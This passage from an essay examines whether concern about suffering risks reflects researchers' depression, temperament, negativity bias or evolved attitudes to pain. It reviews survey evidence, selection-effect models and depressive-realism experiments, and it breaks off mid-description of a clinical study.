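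This defence works better for values than for forecasts. Facts about the world do cause beliefs about it, through observation, and people can test a way of forecasting on questions whose answers they will eventually learn. If gloomy people consistently overestimated the chance of wars and epidemics, we would have an independent reason to distrust their estimates of suffering risks, without first settling any philosophical question. The temperament charge is easier to test in this way than the evolutionary argument, because psychologists can compare gloomy and cheerful people alive today but can't find out what our ancestors expected of the far future.

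### Can someone be biased about values?

Forecasts are biased if they tend to miss in one direction. It is less clear what it would mean for a value to be biased, since events can't prove a value wrong. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics presuppose objectivism, the view that there are truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes. Without such truths, the process that shaped our values can't be faulted for failing to track them.

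Vinding is an objectivist, but he also offers an account of bias that doesn't depend on objectivism. He suggests that you are biased against a moral view if you reject it for reasons you wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, you might refuse to consider a view fairly because the people around you shun it, even though you would accept it if you thought it through. He compares this with politics, where most people would agree that a good policy is good whichever party proposes it. If they like a policy less once the other party adopts it, they are biased by their own standards.

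He also counts ignorance of facts as a source of bias. How extreme pain feels is a factual matter, and people who are wrong about it may also be wrong about how much it matters.

Vinding uses this account to defend suffering-focused views, but critics can use it too. If someone in a deep depression concludes that no happiness could make up for agony, and changes their mind when they recover and remember what happiness is like, by Vinding's standard the earlier judgement was biased. If they still hold the view after recovering, critics lose their best evidence. But the account includes no rule for whose reflection counts. A person in agony and a person in bliss might each think the other had forgotten something important, and few of us have much experience of either state.

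Vinding accepts that some biases can also favour giving priority to suffering. People who already hold this view, and whose friends do too, may look for evidence that confirms it and go along with the group. He thinks these biases more often work against the view, because so few people hold it. He also claims that wishful thinking can't easily favour it, since hardly anyone would want extreme suffering to matter more than anything else. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that Nietzsche tried to believe that suffering is good because this would make his own suffering easier to bear, a comfort that nobody gets from believing that suffering is bad.

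This is a fair reply to the accusation of wishful thinking, but critics who make the temperament charge claim something different, that a gloomy person finds terrible conclusions easier to believe. That can be true even if she would much prefer them to be false.

Evolutionary arguments against other people's values can also undermine one's own. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, makes this point against the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They had argued that evolution undermines the case for favouring ourselves and those close to us, but not the principle of universal benevolence. Kahane replies that if their argument succeeds, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad, and that if we can defend that conviction, their argument against partiality fails. People who give priority to suffering rely on that conviction, so they have particular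 reason to be wary of evolutionary arguments against optimists' values.

### A symmetry test

Kahane notes that there may be debunking explanations of the beliefs on both sides of a dispute. A simple test for any such explanation is to swap the sides and see whether you would still accept it. A critic who thinks a joke about depression is enough to discredit people who worry about suffering risks should accept that a joke about denial is enough to discredit people who don't. A critic who instead requires a measured difference in mood, and evidence that the difference distorts forecasts, should require equally strong evidence for the claim that evolution or wishful thinking explains optimism. There might still be good evidence that one group's judgement is distorted and none about the other's, but a critic has to look for evidence about both.

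Adding a hopeful researcher to the earlier example shows how much a one-sided discount can matter. She is the mirror image of the gloomy one, offering reassurance with probability 0.95 if the risk is not serious and 0.8 even if it is. In every case, you start with a 10% probability that the risk is serious.

| Researcher | Your estimate after an alarm | Your estimate after reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
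| Neutral | 31% | 3% |
| Gloomy | 12% | 3% |
| Hopeful | 31% | 9% |

Suppose the gloomy researcher raises an alarm and the hopeful one, working independently, tells you not to worry. If you allow for both temperaments, the two reports cancel out exactly and your estimate stays at 10%. If you discount the gloomy researcher but treat the hopeful one as neutral, your estimate falls to about 3%, only because you allowed for one researcher's temperament and not the other's.

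## Are the people who hold these views unusually depressed or pessimistic?

No published survey appears to have measured mood or personality among people who work on suffering risks. The closest evidence is about professional philosophers, effective altruists, and members of the public who agree with antinatalist arguments. In one sample of the public, agreement with antinatalism was correlated with depression. The evidence on the other two groups gives little support to the claim that concern about suffering risks is a product of temperament.

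### Antinatalism and depression

The result most useful to critics comes from a survey of 194 Americans in February 2020. Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, measured their depression with a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80 and asked how much they agreed with four statements. Two summarised Benatar's argument about the absence of pain and pleasure. Another was that having children is wrong because of the harm humans do, and the last was that people who expect their children to be miserable shouldn't have any.

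The correlation between depression and agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. That is large for psychology, and it means the two measures share 29% of their variation. Agreement correlated more strongly, at 0.62, with psychopathy, meaning callous and impulsive tendencies in people without a diagnosis. Its correlation with Machiavellianism, a cynical readiness to use other people, was 0.49. The results for psychopathy and Machiavellianism held up when 99 of the same people retook the survey about two months later. Anyone who cites this study to show that such views come from sadness has to explain why psychopathy predicts them better. The respondents who agreed most also seem unlike people who would devote a career to preventing the suffering of others.

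Few of Schönegger's participants were committed antinatalists. Their average score for agreement with antinatalism was 11.2 on a scale from 4 to 20, which indicates slight disagreement. Their average depression score was 40.5, well below the 50 that usually indicates depression. Schönegger sampled no philosophers or self-declared antinatalists, and antinatalism is a different view from concern about suffering risks.

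Careless answers may also have inflated the correlations. Respondents earned 30 cents each, and Schönegger excluded 82 of the original 276 because they couldn't adequately summarise what they had just read. Some careless respondents presumably passed this check. Someone who ticks boxes at random will score about 50 for depression, ten points above the average, and will tend to score above average on psychopathy and antinatalism too. Enough people like this can create a correlation between unrelated scales. The excluded respondents may have had this effect, since putting them back raises the correlation between narcissism and antinatalism from 0.29 to 0.47. In the follow-up, that correlation was zero.

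Schönegger, Maier and Bastos say in *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* that all the earlier studies, including this one, used improvised measures of antinatalism that nobody had tested for reliability. They developed a better scale in four studies with 1,088 participants.

By the time of the follow-up, in May 2020, most American states had gone into lockdown and the news was full of deaths from COVID-19. If gloom about the world turns people into antinatalists, agreement with antinatalism should have risen. It fell slightly, from 11.2 to 10.2, a change that could be due to chance. The people worst affected by the pandemic may not have had time for an online survey, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

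### Philosophers

William James thought that temperament influences philosophers more than arguments do. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson looked for such an influence in 314 professional philosophers, who answered 30 standard questions about their philosophical views, as well as questions about their personality and mental health. Because some correlations would probably look significant by chance among 70 possible views, they applied a strict correction. After it, none of the five main personality traits, which include neuroticism, correlated significantly with any view. Symptoms of depression and anxiety correlated with only one view, that we have no free will (0.21). Philosophers who were more satisfied with their lives were less likely to hold that view (−0.24).

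The survey covered consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, but not antinatalism or how much suffering matters. Negative utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism. Consequentialists were more interested in numbers than other philosophers, but their mood was not detectably different. After the correction, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to count as significant, so the study could have missed modest effects of temperament, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as 0.54.

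How reflectively people think may matter more than whether they are depressed or pessimistic. *Great minds do not think alike* found that some philosophical views were linked to how reflectively philosophers think, even after accounting for education and other differences. For example, less reflective philosophers were more likely to believe in God.

### Effective altruists

In a 2019 survey on mental health in effective altruism, 45% of about 300 respondents reported a formal diagnosis of at least one mental disorder, and 71% either had a diagnosis or suspected a disorder. National rates in the countries where the movement has members don't exceed about 25%, but those rates count people who have a disorder during a given period, while the respondents reported diagnoses from any time in their lives. People with mental health problems are also more likely to fill in a survey about mental health.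 The analyst concluded that there was certainly some selection, but couldn't tell from the data whether people with disorders were drawn to the movement or to the survey. Respondents who were more involved in the movement were not significantly more or less likely to be ill.

A 2021 survey is even easier to misread, because its organisers were looking for people who were struggling and removed four respondents who said they were not. Of those who answered, 66% said they could use support with anxiety and 60% with depression.

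General surveys of the movement are a better guide, because people don't choose to answer them because of their mental health. *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* reports on about 1,500 people who answered optional personality questions in 2018. Men in their twenties scored 0.39 standard deviations lower on neuroticism than other men their age, and men in their thirties scored 0.37 lower. These differences are small to medium, and the opposite of what critics would predict. The survey measured each trait with only two questions, and it couldn't show whether calm people join the movement or anxious people leave it.

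Personality also had little to do with which causes people favoured. The only link with causes that remained significant after correction was that people who scored higher on seeing things from others' point of view were less likely to prioritise the far future. A member of the movement later reanalysed the 2018 data by comparing, for each of 11 causes, the people who made it their top priority with those who would give it nothing. Ten of the 55 comparisons were significant, when about three would be expected by chance. For example, people who put animal welfare first were less emotionally stable than those who would give it nothing. But none of the ten would remain significant under the kind of correction that Yaden and Anderson used, the groups at the extremes were small, and the analysis didn't adjust for differences between men and women. Suffering risks were not among the causes listed.

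Surveys about AI don't answer the question either. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, included personality questions in a survey of about 125 researchers who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, but most of these researchers presumably don't work on suffering risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) relates AI experts' beliefs about risk to their other beliefs, their preferred timelines and their knowledge of safety concepts, but not to their mood. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) does cover mood, using software to estimate it from what participants wrote. People who trusted language models less showed slightly more signs of depression and stress (correlations between −0.12 and −0.15), but distrusting a chatbot is very different from expecting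 astronomical suffering.

### Cause, effect or by-product

Even if a good survey found that suffering-risk researchers were more depressed than similar people, it would not show that depression caused their concern. There are at least two other possible explanations.

The concern might have produced the low mood. Someone who spends all day at work reading about torture and factory farming could well become depressed, just as an oncologist can be exhausted by her work without overestimating how common cancer is. Schönegger suggests that accepting antinatalism could make a person's outlook bleaker, since everyone else goes on having children. Yaden and Anderson recall James saying that his decision to believe in free will had helped him out of a long depression, which would be a case of belief affecting mood. There is some evidence that this isn't a general problem in effective altruism. In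 a large 2022 survey of the movement, most respondents said that their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health, and people focused on the far future didn't differ significantly from the rest. But people made miserable by the movement might have left before the survey.

A third trait might also produce both depression and antinatalism. Dolan (2025), in *Dark traits and depression*, describes a review of 31 studies with more than 15,000 participants, which found that people high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism tend to have more symptoms of depression. Depression and antinatalism might therefore have been correlated in Schönegger's sample partly because both are associated with cynicism. Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2024) set out to replicate Schönegger's result and looked at another possible shared cause, people's most general beliefs about what kind of place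 the world is. Someone who thinks the world is basically bad might be both sadder and more willing to agree that nobody should be born.

To find out whether low mood comes before these views, researchers would have to measure people's mood before they met the arguments and then follow them for years. Even if it does, Schönegger's data can't show whether depressed respondents underrated life or saw it more accurately, though he leans slightly towards the first.

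### How much weight ordinary people give to suffering

Tomasik's small survey hinted that the moral view may be too common for unhappiness to explain it. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked ordinary Americans how they weigh happiness against suffering. (Althaus worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk at the time. The other three authors were at universities.)

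In one study, researchers asked people to imagine a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom feel all the time as if they were falling in love, and the others as if they were being tortured. They asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in another study Caviola and colleagues made both experiences mild. They told participants that the two were equally intense, so that an hour of each would cancel out for the person living through them. The average fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one, which would be a moral weight between Ana's 1 and Ben's 3 in the earlier example. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so a large minority gave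 suffering no extra weight.

In the first study, participants' happiness, both at that moment and in general, had no detectable relation to their answers. This is the most direct evidence on whether low mood raises the moral weight. With 474 participants, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.13 or more. However, it measured happiness with single questions and can't have included many people with severe depression.

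There are reasons not to take the percentages too literally. In one version, the happy people enjoyed the greatest bliss imaginable, scored at +100, while the unhappy ones were only slightly worse off than neutral, at −1. Anyone who added up the scores would be satisfied if 1% were happy, but participants asked for 62%. Perhaps many of them disliked a world where most people are unhappy, however mildly. And when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one new person to an existing world, the asymmetry disappeared. Participants thought that adding an extremely happy person was about as good as adding an extremely unhappy one was bad.

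*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the world's total turns negative, but the ratio varies too much with the wording of the question to support that conclusion. The studies support the more modest claim that giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness is common and doesn't seem to require an unhappy disposition. The view that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering is further from the average answer, though it may not be rare. Caviola and colleagues mention a pilot study in which other psychologists asked people about inflicting a minute of intense pain on one person in exchange for a minute of equally intense pleasure for others. All but one of those asked said that no number of others would be enough. However, the whole study had only 14 participants, and refusing to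 hurt someone is not the same as thinking the result would be worse.

### How a field can be pessimistic when its members are not

Self-selection alone can raise a field's estimates, as in the earlier example of fifty researchers drawn from 10,000 people. To model more fully how large the effect could be, suppose the true probability of some suffering risk is about 5% and many people estimate it. Estimates of small probabilities tend to differ by multiples (one person says 2%, another 10%), so log-odds are a convenient scale. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is about −3 for 5%.

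1. People's log-odds follow a bell curve with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of them give estimates between 2% and 12%. They make errors, but the errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so the group is unbiased in log-odds.
2. Only people whose log-odds are above −1.7, or about 15%, think the risk worth a career.
3. This cutoff is 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so about a tenth of people pass it.
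4. The average log-odds of that tenth is about −1.2, and their average probability is about 23%.

The field's average estimate is nearly five times the true figure, even though none of its members judges in a biased way. They are the people whose errors happened to be large and in the same direction.

The same filter applies to fields that attract optimists. Suppose an industry makes a product that could cause the disaster, and only people whose log-odds of disaster are below −4.3 (a probability of about 1.3%) are comfortable working in it. They also make up a tenth of the population.

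| Group | Share of everyone | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 100% | 7% |
| People who work on preventing the disaster | 10% | 23% |
| People who work in the industry | 10% | 0.9% |

The average for everyone is 7% rather than 5% because a few high estimates pull it up. The two fields' average estimates differ by a factor of about 25, so people in each field might well suspect that something is wrong with people in the other.

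Suppose we add temperament to the model, and gloominess has a correlation of 0.2 with people's log-odds. Those who join the field will then be gloomier than average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the difference in neuroticism between male effective altruists and other men. But removing the effect of gloominess from the researchers' estimates would lower their average only from 23% to about 22%, because nearly all the excess comes from other errors. So even good evidence that the researchers are gloomy would not show that gloominess explains their forecasts.

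Such evidence would also be hard to get. The field has fewer than fifty people, so a difference of 0.35 standard deviations would be distinguishable from chance only if almost all of them answered. In a group that small, many people would be reluctant to answer questions about their mental health.

The model treats all disagreement as error, though some people may give high estimates because they know more. It also assumes that people join because they think the risk is likely, which may not be true of the field's founders. One early researcher has written that he and others with suffering-focused values began to study suffering risks because such risks could in theory be far worse than any more immediate source of suffering, not because they seemed especially likely or easy to reduce. If that is right, the first researchers were selected for their values, and there is no reason to expect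 their initial estimates were higher than anyone else's.

According to the same account, this way of starting also invites other mistakes. Anyone who sets out to find the worst things that could happen, and then looks for reasons why they might, is liable to confirmation bias, however cheerful they are. They are also liable to the winner's curse, because the scenarios that seem most alarming out of many uncertain ones tend to be those they have overestimated.

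People in the field disagree about how much people's forecasts influence whether they join. One answer in *AMA Tobias Baumann Center for Reducing Suffering* attributes most of the disagreement about priorities to moral views, while another says factual beliefs also play a significant role.

Suppose people join the field when the probability they assign to these risks, multiplied by the moral weight they give suffering, reaches 0.15. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 1 will join only if they put the probability at 15% or more, and the estimates of those who join will average 23%. Someone with a weight of 10 needs a probability of only 1.5%. Nearly nine in ten people with that weight will meet the threshold, and their estimates will average about 8%, close to everyone else's. So within the field, the people with the most conventional values should give the highest estimates. If the concern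 came from a pessimistic temperament, we should expect the reverse, because a gloomy person should both give suffering more weight and expect more of it. A survey could test this by asking each researcher for both numbers, without any questions about mood.

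## Does negativity bias make future suffering look larger than it is?

Negativity bias could make future suffering look larger than it is, though less directly than the name suggests. People who study suffering risks could overestimate them without being depressed, because they may share a human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for negativity bias, but they use the term for at least three effects: bad events feel stronger than good ones, they attract more attention, and people may think they happen more often than they do. The stronger feeling is not in itself a mistake. The bias will make a forecast of future suffering too high only if the extra attention or the inflated sense of frequency affects the forecast.

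### How bad events outweigh good ones

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research on subjects from marriage to brain activity. The most convincing studies compare good and bad events of the same size. People report more distress at losing a sum of money than joy at gaining it. In an experiment on self-control, some children began with an empty container and won marbles for doing well, while others began with a full one and lost marbles for mistakes. Those who could lose marbles did better at tasks such as walking as slowly as possible. The effects of bad events also last longer. In a study of everyday life, people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on how they felt the next day.

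The evidence that bad information draws more attention is just as clear. The psychologists Felicia Pratto and Oliver John showed people words for personality traits, such as "sadistic" and "honest", and asked them to name the colour of the ink. People took longer when the trait was bad, apparently because its meaning distracted them. In a second experiment, people were twice as likely to remember the bad traits as the good ones. Changing the proportion of good and bad words made no difference, so the bad ones didn't stand out merely because they were rare.

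There is less evidence that people overcount bad events. Baumeister and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 studies in which people imagined links between minority groups and certain kinds of behaviour, and were more likely to do so if the behaviour was bad. But when other researchers compared people's records of their emotions with their later estimates, people were fairly accurate about the ratio of good feelings to bad. People also report more unpleasant childhood memories than pleasant ones even if they rate their childhoods as happy. Remembering the bad parts better does not necessarily make someone misjudge the whole.

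Extra attention to bad events misleads people only if they fail to correct for it. Suppose a city has 100 kind acts for every 10 cruel ones, and reporters cover half of the cruel acts but only one in twenty of the kind ones. A resident will hear about five of each, and if she takes the news at face value, she will think cruelty is as common as kindness. But if she knows how selective the reporters are, she can recover the correct figures by multiplying the cruel acts she hears about by 2 and the kind ones by 20.

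In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, published the same year, Rozin and Royzman use the term negativity dominance for judging a combination of good and bad to be worse than the sum of one's judgements of its parts. For example, someone might find losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good, yet dislike the two together. Rozin and Royzman also point out that a cockroach's brief touch makes a delicious meal inedible, but no food is so good that its touch would make a plate of cockroaches appetising.

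This could affect how people judge whole futures. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. A reader might feel that the suffering spoils this future, as the cockroach spoils the meal, even if she gives suffering and happiness equal weight when she considers them separately. The future could then seem worse to her, though it wouldn't seem more likely.

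### Is it really a bias?

Vinding thinks the term "negativity bias" is misleading. We normally call people biased when their expectations don't match reality, but negativity bias, as he understands it, is a fact about how people feel. If bad experiences are stronger than good ones, anyone who expects them to be equal is mistaken. He concludes that the research, if anything, supports a focus on reducing suffering.

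Vinding's reply is a good one when it comes to the strength of feelings. If a bad day spoils the next one and a good day doesn't improve it, then preventing a bad day does more for someone than adding a good one. But his reply doesn't cover attention and frequency, although Baumeister and colleagues discuss both in the review he cites. The resident who thinks cruelty is as common as kindness is wrong about her city, even if it feels that way to her.

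People generally overestimate how much an event will affect them, and Baumeister and colleagues report that they do so more for bad events than for good ones. Someone who imagines a catastrophe might therefore overestimate how much its victims would suffer. Memory can have the opposite effect. In a study that followed people for up to four and a half years, the emotional intensity of their bad memories faded faster than that of their good ones, so a researcher who judges extreme pain by remembering her own might underestimate it. It is hard to say which error would be larger, because the memory research covered personal experiences in general, not torture.

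### Gloomy mistakes about the world

The best evidence that negativity can produce false beliefs about society comes from the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, who published a paper on perceptions of moral decline in 2023. They used data from about 12.5 million people. According to their abstract, which MindBlog (2023) reproduced, people in at least 60 countries believe that morality is declining, and they have believed it for at least 70 years. For the United States alone, the two drew on about 200 surveys, according to Columbia Magazine's *Is America in Moral Decline?*

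They then compared how people in different years rated the morality of their contemporaries. If morality had been falling for 70 years, those ratings should have fallen too. Mastroianni told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that the answers had not changed meaningfully on any of the questions.

Steady ratings could hide a decline if people's standards had fallen along with their behaviour. Laboratory games are a better check because they record what people do. In a typical game, a player can be greedy and make more money or be generous and make less. An analysis of 511 such experiments found that cooperation rose by about ten percentage points over about six decades. Mastroianni told PsyPost that he and Gilbert offered people a bonus for estimating the change accurately, and that people guessed cooperation had fallen by about ten points. The bonus makes it less likely that they were just grumbling.

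Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest two causes, in passages quoted by Reason. People seek out bad news about others, and the media supply it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also lose their force, so the past looks better than it was. This would explain why Americans said in 2020 that people in general, whom they had mostly read about, had become less kind, honest and nice since 2005, but that the people they knew personally had improved. In Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”*, an independent team reran one of the studies and gave it five stars out of five for replicability.

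Surveys about poverty give similar results. In 2017 the polling company Ipsos questioned 26,489 people in 28 countries. Our World in Data (2018) reports that 52% of them thought the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had risen over the previous twenty years, when it had fallen. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2017) shows that most people also underestimated vaccination. They thought fewer than half of one-year-olds had received at least one vaccine, when about 85% had.

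Gapminder, a foundation that tests public knowledge of global trends, reports in *Fact Question 3* that only 9% of people in a 2017 survey in 14 countries correctly answered that extreme poverty had almost halved. Sixty percent said it had almost doubled, and the third option was that it had stayed about the same. The correct answer was the most hopeful of the three, so any mistake would look pessimistic. But people who guessed at random would have been right a third of the time, so ignorance alone can't explain a score of 9%.

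The result also doesn't depend on exactly how one measures poverty. Gapminder warns that the figures are very uncertain, but estimates that the share of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from 34% in 1993 to 10.7% in 2013. *How did poverty fall?* (Armentano, Niehaus and Vogl, 2025) uses a line of $2.15 and reports a fall from 44% in 1981 to 9% in 2019.

Vinding accepts that people are too gloomy about poverty, but he thinks they are "grotesquely optimistic" about the lives of a much larger number of animals. In one survey, 58% of American adults said that most farmed animals are treated well, although about 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. Perhaps people overestimate the bad things that reporters cover and underestimate those that go unreported. If so, the public probably underestimates suffering risks, since few people hear about simulated minds that might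 suffer. But a few examples are weak evidence for such a broad pattern, and people who eat meat have another motive for believing that farms treat animals well.

### Do specialists make the same mistakes?

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who work on suffering risks share the public's gloom about society. Most experts have some protection against it because they can replace their impressions with statistics. An economist, for example, can look up whether poverty has risen. There are no such figures for the chance of astronomical suffering, so anyone estimating it has to rely partly on judgement.

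Still, only part of Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation applies to the far future. Fading memories can make the past look too good, but they could distort a forecast only indirectly, by leading the forecaster to believe in a decline that never happened and to assume that it will continue.

Selective exposure seems a more serious worry. Someone who reads and writes about catastrophes for years will probably find them easy to imagine. She may know that her reading is lopsided, but unlike the resident of the city, she can't tell how much to correct for it, because nobody has counted the ways the future might go well that no paper has covered.

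The bias might be weaker for distant events. Rozin and Royzman suggest that as we approach events in space or time, bad ones become worse more quickly than good ones become better. They call the evidence minimal, and the clearest demonstrations come from experiments on animals. If the pattern holds for people thinking about the future, dread should fade faster with distance than hope does, and suffering a thousand years from now should get little of the extra weight we give to tomorrow's dentist appointment.

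Baumeister and colleagues looked hard for exceptions to their rule. They came closest to finding a general one in expectations about the future, because most people are optimistic, at least about their own lives. In a later interview, the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of them said that other researchers had looked too, but that no genuine exceptions had turned up.

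A field can also focus on bad things for reasons unrelated to its members' outlook. Baumeister and colleagues cite a count of more than 17,000 psychology articles, which found that 69% dealt with negative subjects and 31% with positive ones. They suggest that early psychologists had crude measures and so needed to study strong effects, and bad events have the strongest ones. They raise only as a joke the possibility that psychologists are "pessimistic misanthropes or sadists". People who study suffering risks write about terrible outcomes because they want to prevent them. Showing that they are biased would require evidence about their estimates, not just their choice of subject.

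It is also unclear how large a correction the public's errors would justify. Someone who thinks poverty has doubled when it has halved is wrong by a factor of four. If Ana's 5% estimate from the earlier example were too high by the same factor, the right figure would be about 1%. But there is no good reason to expect her estimate to be off by that much, particularly since the factor of four depends on the three answers Gapminder happened to offer.

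A survey could at least test whether the specialists share the public's illusions, by asking them about trends in poverty and cooperation without letting them look up the answers. If they did as badly as everyone else, critics would have some direct evidence. A good score would be less informative, because many people in effective altruism have read a lot about global poverty and would already know the answer.

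### Did evolution exaggerate how bad pain is?

The evolutionary asymmetry objection is that natural selection made pain stronger than pleasure and so skewed our sense of how much pain matters. It applies mainly to the moral weight people give to suffering, not to their forecasts. Baumeister and colleagues explain negativity bias as a whole in much the same way, arguing that overlooking a danger even once can be fatal, while overlooking an opportunity may only lead to regret. They point to people born unable to feel pain, some of whom bite off their fingers or tongues as children. One such person failed to get treatment in time for a ruptured appendix.

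On this account, pain works like a smoke alarm, which has to be loud enough to wake everyone in the house, whatever the size of the fire. Our horror of agony may likewise reflect how urgently our ancestors needed to escape injury, rather than how much agony matters morally.

In a reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding first considers a biological argument. A man who gained great power and fathered dozens of children arguably exceeded the average number of children by more than a man who died young fell short of it, so evolution might have made the greatest pleasures as strong as the worst pains. Vinding doesn't find this wholly convincing, since having many children takes repeated effort, while a single death rules out all further reproduction. Another complication is that suffering uses up an animal's resources, so when most young suffer and die almost immediately, selection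 might make their suffering milder.

Vinding also suggests that evolution may motivate us through cravings rather than through pleasure as a positive good. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and much of the pleasure of eating may be relief from hunger. If all pleasure works like this, the best possible state is one in which nothing is wrong, and no greater pleasure exists to weigh against the worst pains. This view is controversial, and people who have enjoyed a piece of music without first craving it may doubt it.

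Shulman assumes by default that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient, but Vinding objects that he gives no argument for this. Energy efficiency also differs from intensity, since the most energy-efficient pleasure might be extremely mild.

Vinding also points to people who have experienced unusual bliss and still don't think it could make up for suffering. One is the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports deep meditative states and experiences with MDMA but denies that pleasure is a positive good. If people gave suffering priority only because they had never known great happiness, Thisdell should have changed his mind. But Vinding chose people who agree with him, and a fair test would also include people whom such experiences convinced that the bliss was worth almost any amount of suffering.

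He also argues that some beings in agony would say that nothing could compensate for it, and that anyone who weighs their suffering against other people's pleasure is overriding their judgement. The evolutionary objection is strongest against this argument. A badly injured animal needs to stop whatever else it is doing, so evolution would have favoured pain that makes everything else seem unimportant, whether or not it really is unimportant. We should therefore expect people in agony to say that nothing could make up for it, even if something could.

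However, Kahane's warning about evolutionary arguments applies to these critics too. Evolution shaped pleasure as well as pain, so if its influence is a reason to distrust our horror of agony, it is also a reason to distrust our attraction to bliss and our wish for a vast and happy future.

Some writers on the value of the far future note two possible explanations for our strong reaction to suffering. Evolution may have made us care about suffering more than we should, or it may have made suffering more common or more intense than happiness, in which case our reaction is accurate. We can't tell which is right from the reaction alone, because we would expect it in either case.

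Whether a person's moral weight should apply to future minds depends on their reason for it. In the earlier example, Ben gave suffering a weight of 3. Suppose his reason is that the worst pains are about three times as intense as the best pleasures. That may be true of humans and other animals, but it is a fact about how much they suffer, so it doesn't belong in the moral weight. For computer programs built without this imbalance, he should lower his weight to 1, which would reduce his priority from 0.30 to 0.10. If his reason is instead that a missing pleasure harms nobody, he can keep his weight of 3 however intense the pleasures of future minds are.

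## Does depression make judgement more accurate or less?

On average, depression seems to make little difference to accuracy, but more depressed people usually do worse at predicting events. Critics who attribute concern about suffering risks to depression assume that depression distorts judgement. A defender could appeal to depressive realism, the hypothesis that depression sometimes makes judgement more accurate. Both arguments may be irrelevant, because nobody has shown that people in the field are depressed. Still, psychologists have studied whether depression affects the accuracy of judgement since the 1970s.

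### A button and a light

The hypothesis began with four experiments that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Their participants were 288 students, half of whom had reported enough symptoms on a questionnaire to count as depressed. The task went like this:

1. On each trial, the student chose whether to press a button.
2. A green light then came on or stayed off.
3. After many trials, the student rated how much control they had had over the light.
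4. Alloy and Abramson compared this rating with the true amount of control, which they had set themselves.

The true amount is the chance of the light coming on after a press, minus the chance of it coming on without one. Suppose a student presses on 20 trials out of 40, with these results:

| | Light on | Light off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressed | 15 | 5 |
| Did not press | 15 | 5 |

The light came on 75% of the time whether or not the student pressed the button, so the student had no control. In problems like this, students who weren't depressed tended to think they had some control, especially if the light came on often or they wanted it to. The depressed students' ratings were closer to the truth. This was a surprise, because Alloy and Abramson were testing a theory that depressed people underestimate their control.

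Their finding is about control, so it applies most directly to the chance of making a difference, the last factor in the earlier formula for priority. If it held for research on suffering risks, cheerful researchers would overestimate how much their work helps, and depressed ones would judge this more accurately. But the depressed researchers could still be wrong about how likely the risks are.

When the right answer to a task is zero, it is also hard to tell realism from pessimism, because someone who always guesses low will look accurate. *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, a study of psychiatric patients, found that depressed patients were more negative throughout and no more likely than others to reason correctly about control. When they looked more accurate, it was largely because they had applied the wrong rule of thumb to worse information.

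Depressed people may also do better at the task because they press the button less, an explanation that *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* examines. Someone who presses on 36 of the 40 trials will see the light follow a press about 27 times, but will have only four trials that show what happens without a press. Someone who presses on 20 trials can compare the two much better, whatever their mood.

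Another explanation concerns the pauses between trials. The psychologist Rachel Msetfi and her colleagues found depressive realism when the pauses were long but not when they were short. They suggested that people who aren't depressed treat each pause as a time when they didn't press and the light stayed off. Adding 40 pauses to the table would change its bottom row to 15 and 45. The light would then seem to come on only 25% of the time without a press, and the student would seem to have a good deal of control (75% − 25% = 50 percentage points). On this account, the cheerful students overestimate their control because they count the pauses, not because they have a rosy view of themselves.

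### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies, with 7,305 participants in total, that tested depressive realism, the hypothesis that depressed people judge more accurately than others. They found an effect in the predicted direction, but it was only 0.07 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more realistic than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52% of the time. Both groups were too positive on average. The effect was also larger in studies without an objective standard of accuracy (0.15) than in studies with one (0.03), which counts against the hypothesis.

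Most of the early participants were students with mild symptoms. Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell, in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, compared 28 people who were going through a major depressive episode with 39 who were not. To make the effect more likely to appear, they first had about half the participants spend several minutes thinking about the causes and meaning of their feelings, while the others pictured neutral things such as a classroom. If depressed people ignore the pauses because they are brooding, more brooding should make them more accurate. Everyone then did 40 trials with pauses of 15 seconds, and the light came on in 30 of them whatever they pressed.

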